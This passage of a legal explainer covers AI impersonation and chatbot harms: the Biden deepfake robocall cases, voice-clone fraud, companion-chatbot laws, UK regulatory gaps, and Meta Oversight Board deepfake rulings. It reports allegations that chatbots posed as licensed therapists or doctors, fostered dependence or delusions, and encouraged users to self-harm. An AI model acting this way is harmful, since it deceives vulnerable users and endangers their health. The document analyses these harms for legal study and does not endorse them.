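The Telephone Consumer Protection Act does concern the voice. It restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" without the recipient's consent. On 8 February 2024 the FCC ruled that "artificial" includes voices generated by current AI. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) notes that the agency did not accuse Kramer or Lingo of breaking the Act.

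Kramer's calls played a recording, so they would have met the definition even without the ruling. The ruling matters more for calls in which software holds a live conversation. It also covers far more than impersonation, because a generated voice that imitates nobody is as artificial as a copy of Biden's.

### The trial

State prosecutors charged Kramer with two offences, whose wording the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) reproduces:

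- **Voter suppression**, a felony, means knowingly trying to prevent or deter someone from voting on "fraudulent, deceptive, misleading, or spurious grounds or information".
- **Impersonating a candidate**, a misdemeanour, means placing a telephone call in which the caller "falsely represents himself or herself as a candidate for office".

The cases from several counties became a single trial in Belknap County with 11 counts of each offence, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Each felony carried up to seven years in prison and each misdemeanour up to a year in jail. Kramer admitted organising the calls, but on 13 June 2025 the jury acquitted him on every count.

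According to *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025), the consultant's lawyers argued that the voter suppression law did not apply to the primary, which they called a meaningless straw poll because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it. On impersonation, they argued that the message never gave Biden's name and that Biden was not a declared candidate. He had not put his name on the ballot, although he won through write-in votes.

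Ramer thought the jurors had apparently agreed, but juries give no reasons, and these jurors had also heard Kramer call the project his "one good deed this year". The argument about the missing name is weak, because the voice and the catchphrase were meant to identify Biden. The argument about candidacy is stronger, since "candidate" is an element of the offence and a court should read it narrowly. The offence was also hard to apply to a voice clone, because it describes a caller who personally claims to be a candidate. Kramer neither spoke on the recording nor placed the calls, so prosecutors had to argue that he was legally responsible for what others did.

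New Hampshire has since passed laws that fit such conduct better. *Recording Law* lists a 2024 election deepfake law and an offence covering fake audio that took effect in January 2025.

### The civil case

The League of Women Voters, a non-partisan voting rights group, and three voters also sued Kramer, Lingo and the two companies involved in placing the calls. The companies settled. Kramer never responded, so the court treated the plaintiffs' factual allegations as true. In her *Report and Recommendation* for the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire (2025), Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc explained that the acquittal did not prevent a civil judgment under different laws with a lower standard of proof. All three voters had recognised the call as fake and voted anyway, but the Voting Rights Act also prohibits attempts to intimidate voters.

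The judgment followed in November 2025. The table sets out each legal action against Kramer.

| Law | What it required | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Truth in Caller ID Act | Misleading caller ID, with intent to defraud or harm | $6 million fine |
| State voter suppression offence | Knowingly trying to deter voters by deception | Acquitted on 11 counts |
| State candidate impersonation offence | A call falsely claiming to be a candidate | Acquitted on 11 counts |
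| Voting Rights Act | An attempt to intimidate, threaten or coerce voters | Judgment against him |
| Telephone Consumer Protection Act | An artificial or recorded voice, without consent | $1,500 to each voter |
| Two state laws on political calls | Missing information about the sender, or a false origin | $6,000 to each voter |

Only the candidate offence needed someone to be impersonated. The civil results are weak evidence of how the other laws would work in a contested case, because nobody argued Kramer's side. The judge also assumed, without deciding, that private plaintiffs can sue under the relevant part of the Voting Rights Act. A League official nevertheless called the decision a "critical precedent", according to the League of Women Voters.

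The injunction that Saint-Marc drafted binds only Kramer. It bars him from making automated election calls with a recording "convincingly altered or manipulated to misrepresent someone" as saying something they did not say, unless that person has consented. The wording closely follows Merriam-Webster's definition of "deepfake", which the FCC had quoted in its own order, so a dictionary's description of a popular term has become part of a court order.

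Kramer has refused to pay either the $22,500 he owes the voters or the federal fine, according to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*.

### Faked relatives, colleagues and job applicants

Voice cloning is more often used to take money. CyberScoop reported that, according to the FBI, scams using cloned voices of distressed relatives had cost Americans nearly $900 million. Senator Maggie Hassan wrote to four voice-cloning companies, including ElevenLabs, to ask how they prevent fraud.

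Criminals can also fake a whole meeting. In January 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with AI-generated imitations of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee authorised 15 transfers worth $25 million, according to National Law Review's *Deepfakes-as-a-Service Meets State Laws* (2026).

Other fakes are used to get jobs. The security company Pindrop examined 300 job applicants' profiles and found that more than a third were entirely fabricated, some with deepfake interviews. An invented applicant doesn't impersonate anyone, but an employer deceived into paying wages may still have a fraud case, as the victims of romance scams do.

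The table applies four laws to these cases and to a labelled parody, assuming that each law has jurisdiction.

| Case | California, section 528.5 | Texas, online impersonation felony | FTC rule | Telephone Consumer Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A caller uses a clone of a grandson's voice to ask for bail money | Covered | Probably not covered, because he uses no website | Not covered, because the grandson is a private individual | Covered |
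| A faked finance chief orders a transfer on a video call | Covered | Uncertain, because it depends on whether the call counts as a message through a website | Probably covered | Probably not covered, because it is not an ordinary telephone call |
| An invented applicant attends a video interview | Not covered | Not covered | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| A labelled parody account mocks a mayor | Not covered | Possibly covered | Not covered | Not covered |

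The grandson's case is the clearest gap in the FTC rule, and the proposed extension to individuals would close it. It will sometimes be hard to decide whether a listener or viewer was deceived. FTC commissioner Mark Meador told CyberScoop that people suspend disbelief when they watch many deepfakes, as they do with film effects, so the agency will probably have to judge case by case.

A definition in a company's insurance policy may matter more to it than any of these laws. Standard crime policies exclude "voluntary parting", where an employee knowingly authorised the payment, and this typically applies even if a convincing fake tricked the employee. Companies can buy extra cover for such deception, but it is typically limited to $100,000 to $250,000, far less than Arup lost.

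### Digital replicas

Newer laws protect a person's voice or appearance against imitation, whether or not the imitator claims to be that person. Tennessee's ELVIS Act (Ensuring Likeness Voice and Image Security Act), in force since July 2024, defines a voice as a sound "readily identifiable" with a particular person, including a simulation. An unauthorised song in a singer's cloned voice can therefore be unlawful even if the uploader admits that AI made it. California's impersonation offence would not apply to that song because nobody is deceived about who uploaded it.

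The Tennessee Act also covers anyone who knowingly distributes a tool whose "primary purpose or primary effect" is to make unauthorised replicas. As with the nudification laws, a general voice generator would be harder to bring under that clause than one advertised for copying famous singers.

Recording Law counts at least seven states with comparable protections passed since 2024. The count is approximate, as the guide also lists Georgia as having no law on sexual deepfakes, which overlooks the 2020 offence. The state laws it describes differ considerably:

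- Montana created property rights in a person's name, voice and appearance, with damages of up to $50,000 per incident.
- Arkansas covers AI copies of a voice made for commercial purposes, which would leave out a clone made to humiliate a neighbour.
- Pennsylvania created a crime of passing off a forged likeness or voice as genuine with intent to defraud or injure. It calls the crime "digital forgery", the same words that Congress uses for a fabricated intimate image.

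A federal bill, the NO FAKES Act, would create a national right against unauthorised digital replicas, but neither chamber of Congress had passed it by June 2026. All these laws protect real people, so they don't cover the invented job applicant either.

### An assistant with partial permission

Impersonation offences depend on the absence of consent, but people who let AI assistants write and speak for them may consent to only some of what the assistants say. Suppose a woman lets an assistant answer routine email in her name, and it accepts a builder's quote for a new kitchen. The builder believes she wrote the message. She never approved it, but no other person pretended to be her.

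Neither California's offence nor Texas's would apply, because each requires a person who intended harm or fraud. The assistant is not legally a person, and its developer knew nothing about the kitchen. Her problem falls under contract law instead. Nearly every US state has adopted a uniform act under which software can form a contract for its user even if nobody reviewed what it did, so she might have to pay, or at least dispute the charge.

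The result changes if a former partner still has access to the assistant and tells it to send her employer a resignation letter. He has knowingly used her name to harm her. He could argue that she allowed the assistant to write as her, but she gave that permission only for her own messages.

A colleague with limited permission is a harder case. A manager might let her deputy use a clone of her voice for routine calls, and the deputy might use it to approve a payment to himself. The California and Texas laws apply only when consent is missing, and neither has a clause on exceeding consent. A defence lawyer could cite *Van Buren*, the police database case, to argue that misusing permission differs from having none. But that case concerned a different statute, and most judges would probably find that the manager had not consented to this call. Prosecutors could avoid the argument by charging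 fraud.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act depends on the consent of the person who answers. If a manager has an AI assistant phone strangers at home in a copy of her own voice, the calls can be unlawful even though she approved every word, because the strangers did not agree to receive them.

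## Harms from chatbots where nobody is impersonated

The invented job applicant in the previous section fell outside every impersonation law because he was not a copy of anyone. Chatbots can also cause harm without imitating a real person, so those laws miss it too. A chatbot might let a lonely woman believe it is a man, tell her it is a qualified therapist, keep her talking until she neglects her friends, or encourage her to hurt herself. Often nobody else sees the conversation, and fraud law does not help if she has not lost any money.

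### "AI companion" and "AI psychosis"

Of the two popular labels for these harms, only "AI companion" has become a defined term. People use it for chatbots that offer friendship, romance or emotional support, such as the characters on Character.AI. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (2025) defines a companion as an application that prompts users to engage with it "in an emotionally meaningful way", and lists AI friends and AI girlfriends as synonyms.

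"AI psychosis", a term that spread through the press in 2025, refers to cases in which long conversations with a chatbot seem to create or strengthen a person's delusions. It is not a recognised diagnosis, and neither New York nor California used it in its law on AI companions. It would make a poor legal definition because a claimant would have to prove both an illness and its cause. The cause would be hard to prove, since the illness may be what led someone to talk to a chatbot all night. The term also leaves out people who are dependent or suicidal but not deluded.

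New York's law, in force since 5 November 2025, covers a system "designed to simulate a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user". According to the New York State Senate's *§ 1700. Definitions* (2025), the system must do so in all of these ways:

- remembering earlier conversations and the user's preferences, to personalise the exchange and keep it going;
- asking emotional questions that go beyond answering the user;
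- keeping up a dialogue about the user's personal matters.

California's law followed in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a "companion chatbot" as an AI system that gives "adaptive, human-like responses" and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by having human-like features and sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* calls California's definition slightly broader than New York's because it does not mention memory or unprompted questions. A bigger difference is that New York's definition depends on what the system is designed to do, while California's depends on what it can do.

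Both states exclude customer service bots and tools for a company's internal use. California also excludes video game characters that can discuss only the game, and voice-activated speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

### What operators must do

New York's *General Business Law Section 1701*, as published by Public.law, requires operators of companion chatbots to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or talk of self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general enforces the law, according to Mondaq's *State companion bot laws*.

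Chatbot operators in California must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and publish its details. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the child to engage in sexual conduct. A teenager who gives a false age may therefore not get these protections. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

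Neither law directly addresses dependence. California's comes closest, by requiring that known minors get a reminder to take a break at least every three hours. The two protocols don't have to cover delusions either. If a man becomes convinced over several weeks that a chatbot has revealed a secret mission to him, but never mentions suicide or self-harm, his messages need not trigger a referral.

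### Assistants that people use as companions

Many people confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT, although the word "companion" suggests a product sold for friendship. *Talking to machines*, a survey by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, asked 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 about their use of chatbots in early 2026. Of these children, 78% had used an assistant and 8% a companion. Half of the assistant users had used one for personal or social reasons. They made up about 39% of all the children surveyed, nearly five times the share who had used a companion.

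"Personal or social reasons" is a wide category, though, and includes asking about physical health. Among children who had used either kind of chatbot, 22% had talked to one about their feelings or challenges, and 17% had chatted with one about their interests or "hung out" with it. British figures are lower. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports Ofcom's finding that 9% of chatbot users aged 8 to 17 had used one for company or someone to talk to.

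Adults also prefer general products. In a survey of 2,028 people by the UK government's AI Security Institute, a third had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction, most often a general assistant (Briefly, *Third of UK citizens have used AI for emotional support, research reveals*).

California's definition probably covers such assistants. Its exclusion for productivity and technical help applies only to a bot "used only for" those and similar purposes, and millions of people use ChatGPT for more than that. Crowell & Moring's *California’s Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* warned that the definition might even cover website chatbots and virtual assistants with harmless purposes.

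New York's law is less clear. The state excludes any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, however people use it. A lawyers' note, Mondaq's *New York's safeguards for AI companions are now in effect*, reads the law as covering chatbots that merely act as companions. That reading is hard to reconcile with the word "designed", unless the company itself built in the memory and the emotional questions. A company could also argue that it markets its assistant mainly for work.

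| Chatbot | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| A romantic character that remembers the user and asks about her day | Covered | Covered |
| A general assistant in which a user confides every night | Probably covered | Uncertain |
| A virtual friend that forgets everything after each session | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| A friendly chatbot that never asks an unprompted emotional question | Covered if it can sustain a relationship | Not covered |
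| A game character that can discuss only the game | Not covered | Not covered, unless it has all the listed features |

The name has therefore caused a problem in New York similar to the one "deepfake" caused in Texas, where the 2023 definition was limited to video. California's legislators used the same word as New York's but avoided most of the problem by basing the definition on what the chatbot can do. However, companies with harmless products may have to comply as a result.

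The newer phrase "intimate functionality" describes a feature instead of a product. Tech Policy Press' *Intimate functionality* argues that regulators need to get the terminology right and recommends a technical standard that the engineering body IEEE published in June 2026. The standard covers general-purpose AI that emulates empathy to build a relationship with the user, whether companies market it as a companion, an assistant or an agent.

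### Telling users they are talking to a machine

California's first bot disclosure law, passed in 2018, forbids misleading people online about a bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message, but only when the aim is to make a sale or influence a vote. The law would not cover a chatbot that pretends to be a man in love with the user unless it was also used for one of those purposes.

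| Law | Who must be told | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 | People whom a bot would otherwise mislead for a sale or a vote | Leaves out friendship and emotional support |
| New York, 2025 | Every user of an AI companion | Applies only to companions |
| California, SB 243 | Known minors, and adults if a reasonable person would be misled | Applies only to companions |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | People who interact directly with an AI system | No notice is needed if the fact is obvious |

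New York requires a notice at the start of a conversation, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours after that, according to Counsel Stack's *§ 1702 — Notifications* (2026). A draft of California's bill that a State Assembly committee analysed in 2025 also required repeated reminders for users in general, but the final version requires them only for known minors.

The EU's duty, which has applied since 2 August 2026, is the broadest because it does not depend on the kind of product or the provider's motive. Providers must design their systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious in the context to someone reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. This test protects users less than the Commission's approach to deep fakes, which covers content that would mislead a foreseeable group such as children. Context should still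 matter, so an app for lonely pensioners may need a notice that a programmers' tool does not.

Disclosure is a good remedy for deception by companies that obey the law, but the romance scammers described earlier do not obey it. Disclosure does much less about dependence or self-harm. Most people who use a companion app become attached even though they know they are talking to software, so a notice every three hours gives them no new information.

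### Chatbots that claim to be doctors

A chatbot that calls itself a psychologist may not be impersonating any particular psychologist. Licensing laws avoid this problem because they restrict who can use a professional title or do the work. In 2025 California extended its bans on falsely implying a healthcare licence to companies that use the forbidden terms in advertising their AI, or whose AI uses them with users. Illinois went further that year and banned anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it.

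The two approaches leave different gaps. California's applies only when a chatbot claims to be licensed, so one that gives the same bad advice without using a title would not be covered. The Illinois law applies without such a claim, but it depends on what counts as therapy. A companion chatbot that comforts a grieving user every evening might count as providing therapy or only conversation.

Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, under an older law, the Medical Practice Act. In its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, the Pennsylvania Department of State asked a court to stop the company from practising medicine unlawfully. The Act allows an injunction without proof that anyone was injured, which helps when the harm happens in private. The company could argue that its characters are fictional, like a doctor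 played by an actor, but that defence is weaker if a character answers users' questions about their own symptoms.

General-purpose assistants can face the same claim. In September 2026, CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* described a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment. His claim does not depend on whether ChatGPT is a companion chatbot or whether "AI psychosis" is a real condition.

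### Suing without a dedicated offence

Most of the other cases also rely on general law. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies over the death of her 14-year-old son, alleging that its chatbots had drawn him into an exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts. She argued, among other things, that the app was a defective product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused his death.

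Kentucky's attorney general sued the company and its founders the same month. He alleges that they marketed Character.AI as safe for young users while it exposed minors to sexual content and self-harm material, and that they collected children's data without parental consent. The complaint has five counts and asks for $2,000 per wilful violation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026). The complaint also alleges that some characters called themselves "psychologists", "therapists" and "doctors". In October the state added that chatbots had sometimes advised users to cut, starve or kill themselves, according to Horwitz's *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (2026).

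Consumer protection law fits these facts well, because the alleged wrong is a false promise of safety and the product's category doesn't matter. The law would be harder to use against a company that openly warned of its chatbot's risks.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Forty attorneys general then asked for safeguards in any sale, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The company had voluntarily limited what minors could do on the app, but the states pointed out that a buyer could reverse those limits. Bankruptcy does not generally prevent a state from seeking an injunction, though it makes penalties harder to collect.

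| Legal theory | Case | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defective product and negligence | Garcia v. Character Technologies | Settlement |
| Consumer protection and children's privacy | Kentucky v. Character Technologies | No ruling reported |
| Practising medicine without a licence | Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies | Injunction requested |
| Data protection | Italy's privacy regulator against Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika | €5 million fine in 2025 |

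The Italian regulator fined Luka, Replika's developer, because the company lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data and had inadequate age checks. The regulator did not have to prove that Replika had harmed anyone.

### Private chats and the UK's Online Safety Act

In Britain the main obstacle is how the Online Safety Act classifies services. In February 2026, Ofcom explained why it could not investigate images made by the standalone Grok service. It said a chatbot is wholly outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search multiple websites or databases, and it cannot generate pornography.

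The conditions concern how a service works rather than how dangerous it is. Suppose a chatbot tells a girl in a private conversation how to hide her self-harm. If it wrote the answer without searching the web, the Act's duties on illegal content and children's safety do not apply to that answer. If she posts the answer on a social network, the duties can apply because it has become content shared between users.

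A private companion chatbot can fall within the Act if it provides pornography. Ofcom has investigated the age checks at Novi, whose companion service had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly UK users in late 2025, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service*. The duty at issue is to keep children away from pornography, and it does not cover dependence or bad advice.

In February the UK government promised to close the "legal loophole" and make all chatbot providers comply with the duties on illegal content. The House of Lords voted on 18 March to go further and make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. The government preferred regulation to a new offence, and the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, passed in April, lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act by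 regulations.

The power applies to any "AI service", meaning an internet service that can generate AI content, whatever proportion of its content is AI-generated. This British definition avoids the word "companion", which creates doubt about whether New York's law covers general assistants. But ministers can use the power only against illegal content and the use of AI to commit or facilitate certain serious offences, so it doesn't reach output that is dangerous but lawful. Regulations could therefore cover a chatbot that encourages suicide, but probably not one that pretends to be human or makes a user dependent on it.

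Australia's industry codes, which began to apply to age-restricted material on 9 March 2026, are wider in this respect. According to eSafety's *From homework to heartache*, they require certain AI services, including companions, to help keep children from illegal content and from material on self-harm, disordered eating and suicidal thoughts. The maximum penalty is A$54.6 million.

British ministers also have a separate power, under the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, to require services to restrict children's use of particular features (Osborne Clarke, *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties*, 2026). The government had consulted on minimum ages and time limits for chatbots. The power applies even when the content is legal, so it could address dependence on chatbots, but only among children.

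The government had not yet used its power over AI services when it opened a consultation on 8 December. In *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport asks which services the rules should cover, including image generators and tools that act on a user's behalf. The consultation closes on 26 January 2027, and ministers plan to put regulations before Parliament later that year. Until those regulations take effect, a chatbot that meets Ofcom's three conditions remains outside the Act, even if what it writes to a user would be illegal.

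## What platform rules took from the same words

Many victims deal with a website long before they see a lawyer, and websites have their own rules on these harms. Like a legal definition, a platform rule has elements, which a reviewer must find before removing or labelling a post. The rules of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, are easier to study than most because its Oversight Board publishes long decisions that quote them. Meta set up the Board in 2020 as a quasi-independent body. The Board's rulings on individual posts bind the company, but its wider recommendations do not.

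### "Manipulated media" and the Biden video

Until 2024, Meta removed "manipulated media", but its rule was narrower than the term suggests. It covered only videos made or altered with AI in a way an average person would not notice. The video also had to mislead that person into thinking its subject "said words that they did not say". Parody and satire were exempt. The rule therefore did not cover audio-only fakes, videos altered without AI, or videos that only showed people doing things they had not done.

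In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip of President Biden. In the original footage, Biden put an "I Voted" sticker above his adult granddaughter's chest, where she had asked him to, and kissed her on the cheek. Someone had looped the moment of contact so that he seemed to be groping her, and the caption called him a paedophile. Another user reported the post as hate speech. Meta closed the report automatically, and on appeal a human reviewer left the post up.

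The Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024) agreed that the rule did not cover the clip, because the clip had not been altered with AI and misrepresented what Biden did, not what he said. The slurred Pelosi video would have failed the same two requirements. The loop in the Biden clip was also too obvious to fool an average viewer, so a broader definition might not have covered it either.

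The Board still called the rule incoherent, because it depended on how the content was made rather than on the harm it could do. It recommended extending the rule to sound, actions and every method of editing. It also told Meta to label manipulated media that broke no other rule instead of removing it.

Meta agreed to all three changes, according to the Oversight Board's *Meta Makes Significant Changes to Manipulated Media Policy*. Meta later changed its original label, "Made with AI", to "AI info". The newer wording does not imply that AI made the whole picture, so it is fairer to a photographer who only retouched a real one.

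### How a video gets a label

Meta has two main labels for AI content, the ordinary "AI info" and a stronger "High Risk" one. In a March 2026 decision on a video about the Israel-Iran conflict, the Oversight Board found that a video gets even the ordinary label only if the uploader discloses the use of AI or someone escalates the post to Meta's policy team. Someone who wants to deceive has little reason to disclose it. Meta may penalise users who fail to disclose, and the Board said it should explain those penalties clearly. According to TechSpot, the Board was also concerned that Meta attached Content Credentials, an industry standard for recording where a file came from, inconsistently even to content from its own AI tools.

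For the stronger label, Meta asks whether a post is particularly likely to deceive the public about something important. Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Hungarian Politician* (2026) concerns a clip of Péter Magyar, then Hungary's main opposition leader, apparently losing his temper about automated campaign calls. Meta didn't label the clip because it seemed to be a joke. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Address AI-Generated Video of Politician Posted Before Hungarian Election* (2026), the Board took up the case in April 2026 but had to drop it in May because the user had deleted the post.

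In November 2025, the Oversight Board allowed an altered video about the former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte to stay on Facebook, although fact-checkers had rated similar videos false, according to Dataconomy's *Oversight Board permits manipulated Duterte video on Facebook* (2025).

### The councillor and the campaigner

Meta's bullying policy has a separate rule against "unwanted manipulated imagery". It applies only if the person depicted reports the image, and adult public figures cannot use the rule.

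In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a fake video in which a Labour councillor in Scotland says that refugees are welcome even if they rape women. The councillor reported it to Meta, but no human reviewed her report or her appeal. When the Oversight Board asked about the case, Meta replied that the bullying rule did not protect her because she was a public figure. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026) adds that the video did not merit a label because it seemed comic.

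In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), the Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove a fake video of a councillor, but only because a majority thought it accused refugees as a group of sexual crimes. The majority found that the fabrication alone justified a "High Risk" label. One minority thought an "AI info" label was enough, and another would have removed the video as misinformation. If the video had shown the councillor praising an unpopular tax, most of the Board would presumably have left it up.

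The video resembles the kind that Meta's rule targeted before 2024, an AI fake of a politician saying words she never said. Meta might not have removed it then either, because it considered the video satire and because her lips did not quite match the sound. But the reform that widened the definition also replaced removal with a label, and Meta did not label this video.

The other case concerned a young Muslim woman in Europe who gave a news interview about women's health. Someone altered the footage to show her claiming to hold an official health post, exercising absurdly and giving diet advice while eating junk food. She was a private individual, but Meta's *AI-Generated Video of Female Campaigner* (2026) explains that its rule on unwanted manipulated imagery did not cover "fabrication or misrepresentation of a person's actions or conduct". More than two years earlier, the Board had criticised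 the manipulated-media rule for not covering fabricated actions.

The Board overturned that decision too. According to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Oversight Board Orders Facebook Deepfakes Removed* (2026), the Board found that the video broke the bullying policy and asked Meta to extend the rule to fakes of private individuals saying or doing things they never said or did. Fakes mocking the woman had tens of millions of views online. Constantin (2026), in *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*, counted nine recommendations across the two cases and reported that Meta had 60 days to respond.

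### "Derogatory sexualized photoshop"

Meta's rule on sexual fakes, named after a brand of editing software, bans "derogatory sexualized photoshop or drawings". This includes putting a real person's face on a nude body or a body in a sexually suggestive pose. Meta considers such images inherently unwanted, so the victim does not have to report them herself.

In 2024 the Oversight Board applied this rule to explicit AI images of two famous women, one from India and one from the United States. According to the Board's *New Decision Addresses Meta’s Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images*, both images broke the rule because they combined a real woman's face with a different nude body. The definition covered both images, but the Board thought the rule's name was misleading. It recommended replacing "derogatory" with "non-consensual" and "photoshop" with a general term for manipulated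 media. It also wanted Meta to move the rule from its bullying policy to its policy on sexual exploitation.

The name of a platform rule matters more than the title of a statute, because people who report posts have no lawyer to explain what the rule covers. Someone who finds an admiring AI nude of a singer may not think of it as "derogatory" or "photoshop". By June 2026 Meta had changed neither word. It said it was still working on "photoshop" and did not expect to replace "derogatory". In October 2025, however, it had added AI-generated images to its rule on non-consensual intimate imagery.

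Reviewers can also apply such a rule too broadly. The Oversight Board's *Derogatory Image of Candidates for U.S. Elections* (2024) concerns a picture of politicians that Meta removed and then admitted it should have left up.

### A video of someone's friend

In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video, reportedly made with AI, of a woman adjusting a tight dress so that her underwear showed in a few frames. Two users reported it as pornography, but nobody at Meta reviewed their reports. One of the two told the Board that the woman was a friend who had closed her account, and that the person who posted the video kept making sexualised content with her image.

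The Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* shows how four of Meta's rules applied to the same eight seconds:

| Meta's rule | What a reviewer must find | Whose report counts | Meta's view of the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity | Nudity, or a focus on certain body parts | Anyone's | Visible only to adults |
| Derogatory sexualized photoshop | A real person's face on a nude, nearly nude or sexually posed body | Anyone's | Not explicit enough |
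| Non-consensual intimate imagery | A private, non-commercial setting, near nudity or a sexual pose, and a sign that consent was missing | Mainly that of the person shown | A violation only if she had reported it |
| Impersonation | An account that poses as someone else | Anyone's | Not applied, because the rule concerns accounts and not single posts |

Meta defines "near nudity" more broadly in the rule on intimate imagery than in the first two rules, so the same underwear counted as near nudity under that rule but not under the other two. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review* argues that Meta should have treated the post as two harms, a sexual image made without consent and a fabricated likeness, both of which Meta left out by judging the post as nudity.

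A "vengeful context", such as a caption that suggests revenge, is one sign that consent is missing. This repeats the assumption behind "revenge porn", but it does less damage here than in the English offence of 2015 because it is only one of several signs. The others are evidence from an independent source, such as the police or the media, and a report from the person shown or someone with the same name. A private individual usually has to rely on her own report. Meta told the Board that without a report it had no indication that the woman was "a real person".

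The Board ordered the video's removal in June 2026. It held that AI-generated sexual impersonation is non-consensual by default and asked Meta to add it to the list of signs. It also proposed letting users name trusted friends or relatives who could report on their behalf.

In *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video* (2026), last updated in September, Meta rejected the new sign as not "operationally feasible". It argued that people sometimes share AI images of themselves, and that treating AI as evidence of missing consent could remove those images too. The Board's sign would apply only to imitations of real people, which weakens the objection. But a reviewer would still have to learn that a real woman existed, which Meta had failed to do.

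Meta could have learned this from the friend's report, which makes the proposal about trusted friends more important. Meta is still assessing the proposal, and worries that strangers would make false claims against images that people had shared willingly. The proposal would not have helped this woman unless she had named a trusted friend before closing her account. Some Board members therefore wanted Meta to accept reports from anyone who recognises the person in an image, if that person has no account.

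Experts also warned the Board that many platforms define sexual harm too narrowly for some communities, where an AI video of a fully clothed woman in public with men can lead to a forced marriage or an honour killing. None of Meta's rules on sexual content would cover such a video. Under Meta's interpretation in the campaigner's case, it would not count as "unwanted manipulated imagery" either, because it fabricates conduct.

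### "Celeb-bait" and the invented monk

Meta does act against impersonation in a single post if a scammer uses a famous person's image, which the industry calls "celeb-bait". In 2025 the Oversight Board criticised Meta for doing too little about these scams, and the company replied that it was testing facial recognition, according to Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough to fight celeb deepfake scams*. The Board later considered similar face-matching to protect people from sexual fakes, but rejected it because of the risks of surveillance and bias.

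Invented personas are harder for these rules to cover, as they were for the impersonation laws. In January 2026 a Facebook page posted an AI video of a Buddhist monk who seemed to be taking part in the Walk for Peace, a real march to Washington. He asked for "warmth, love and prayers", and the caption linked to a page selling subscriptions. Three users reported the post as a scam.

In the Oversight Board's *Meta Must Bring in New Measures To Better Identify AI Scam Content* (2026), a majority agreed with Meta that the post could stay up. It did not break the rule on "brand bait" because it did not falsely claim to represent an organisation. Nor did it count as charity fraud, partly because it made no urgent request, a condition that reviewers apply but Meta's published rule does not mention. The Board asked Meta to drop that condition and found that the post's video should have had an "AI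 info" label.

The majority also relied on disclaimers saying that the page was an AI narrator and the project unofficial. A minority found these unconvincing because viewers had to click through to the creator's profile or the subscription page to see them. The minority has the better argument on this point. When the Eighth Circuit treated Kohls's Harris video as a labelled parody, the label was in the title of the post.

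### What a 48-hour request must contain

The TAKE IT DOWN Act lets people request the removal of intimate images posted without their consent, whatever a company's own rules call the abuse. Digital Watch's *FTC begins TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement* lists Meta, TikTok, X, YouTube's parent company Alphabet, and the dating companies Bumble and Match Group among those the FTC wrote to before the removal duty began on 19 May 2026. A woman who finds the same fake nude of herself on Instagram and in a dating profile can therefore send both companies the same request.

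According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a valid request must identify the image, state that it is non-consensual, and include contact details and a physical or electronic signature from the person shown or someone authorised to act for them. Under the Act, victims do not have to classify the image as "revenge porn" or a "deepfake", prove a motive or know whether AI was involved. This is useful because they may not be able to tell whether a picture is fake or a real one taken secretly.

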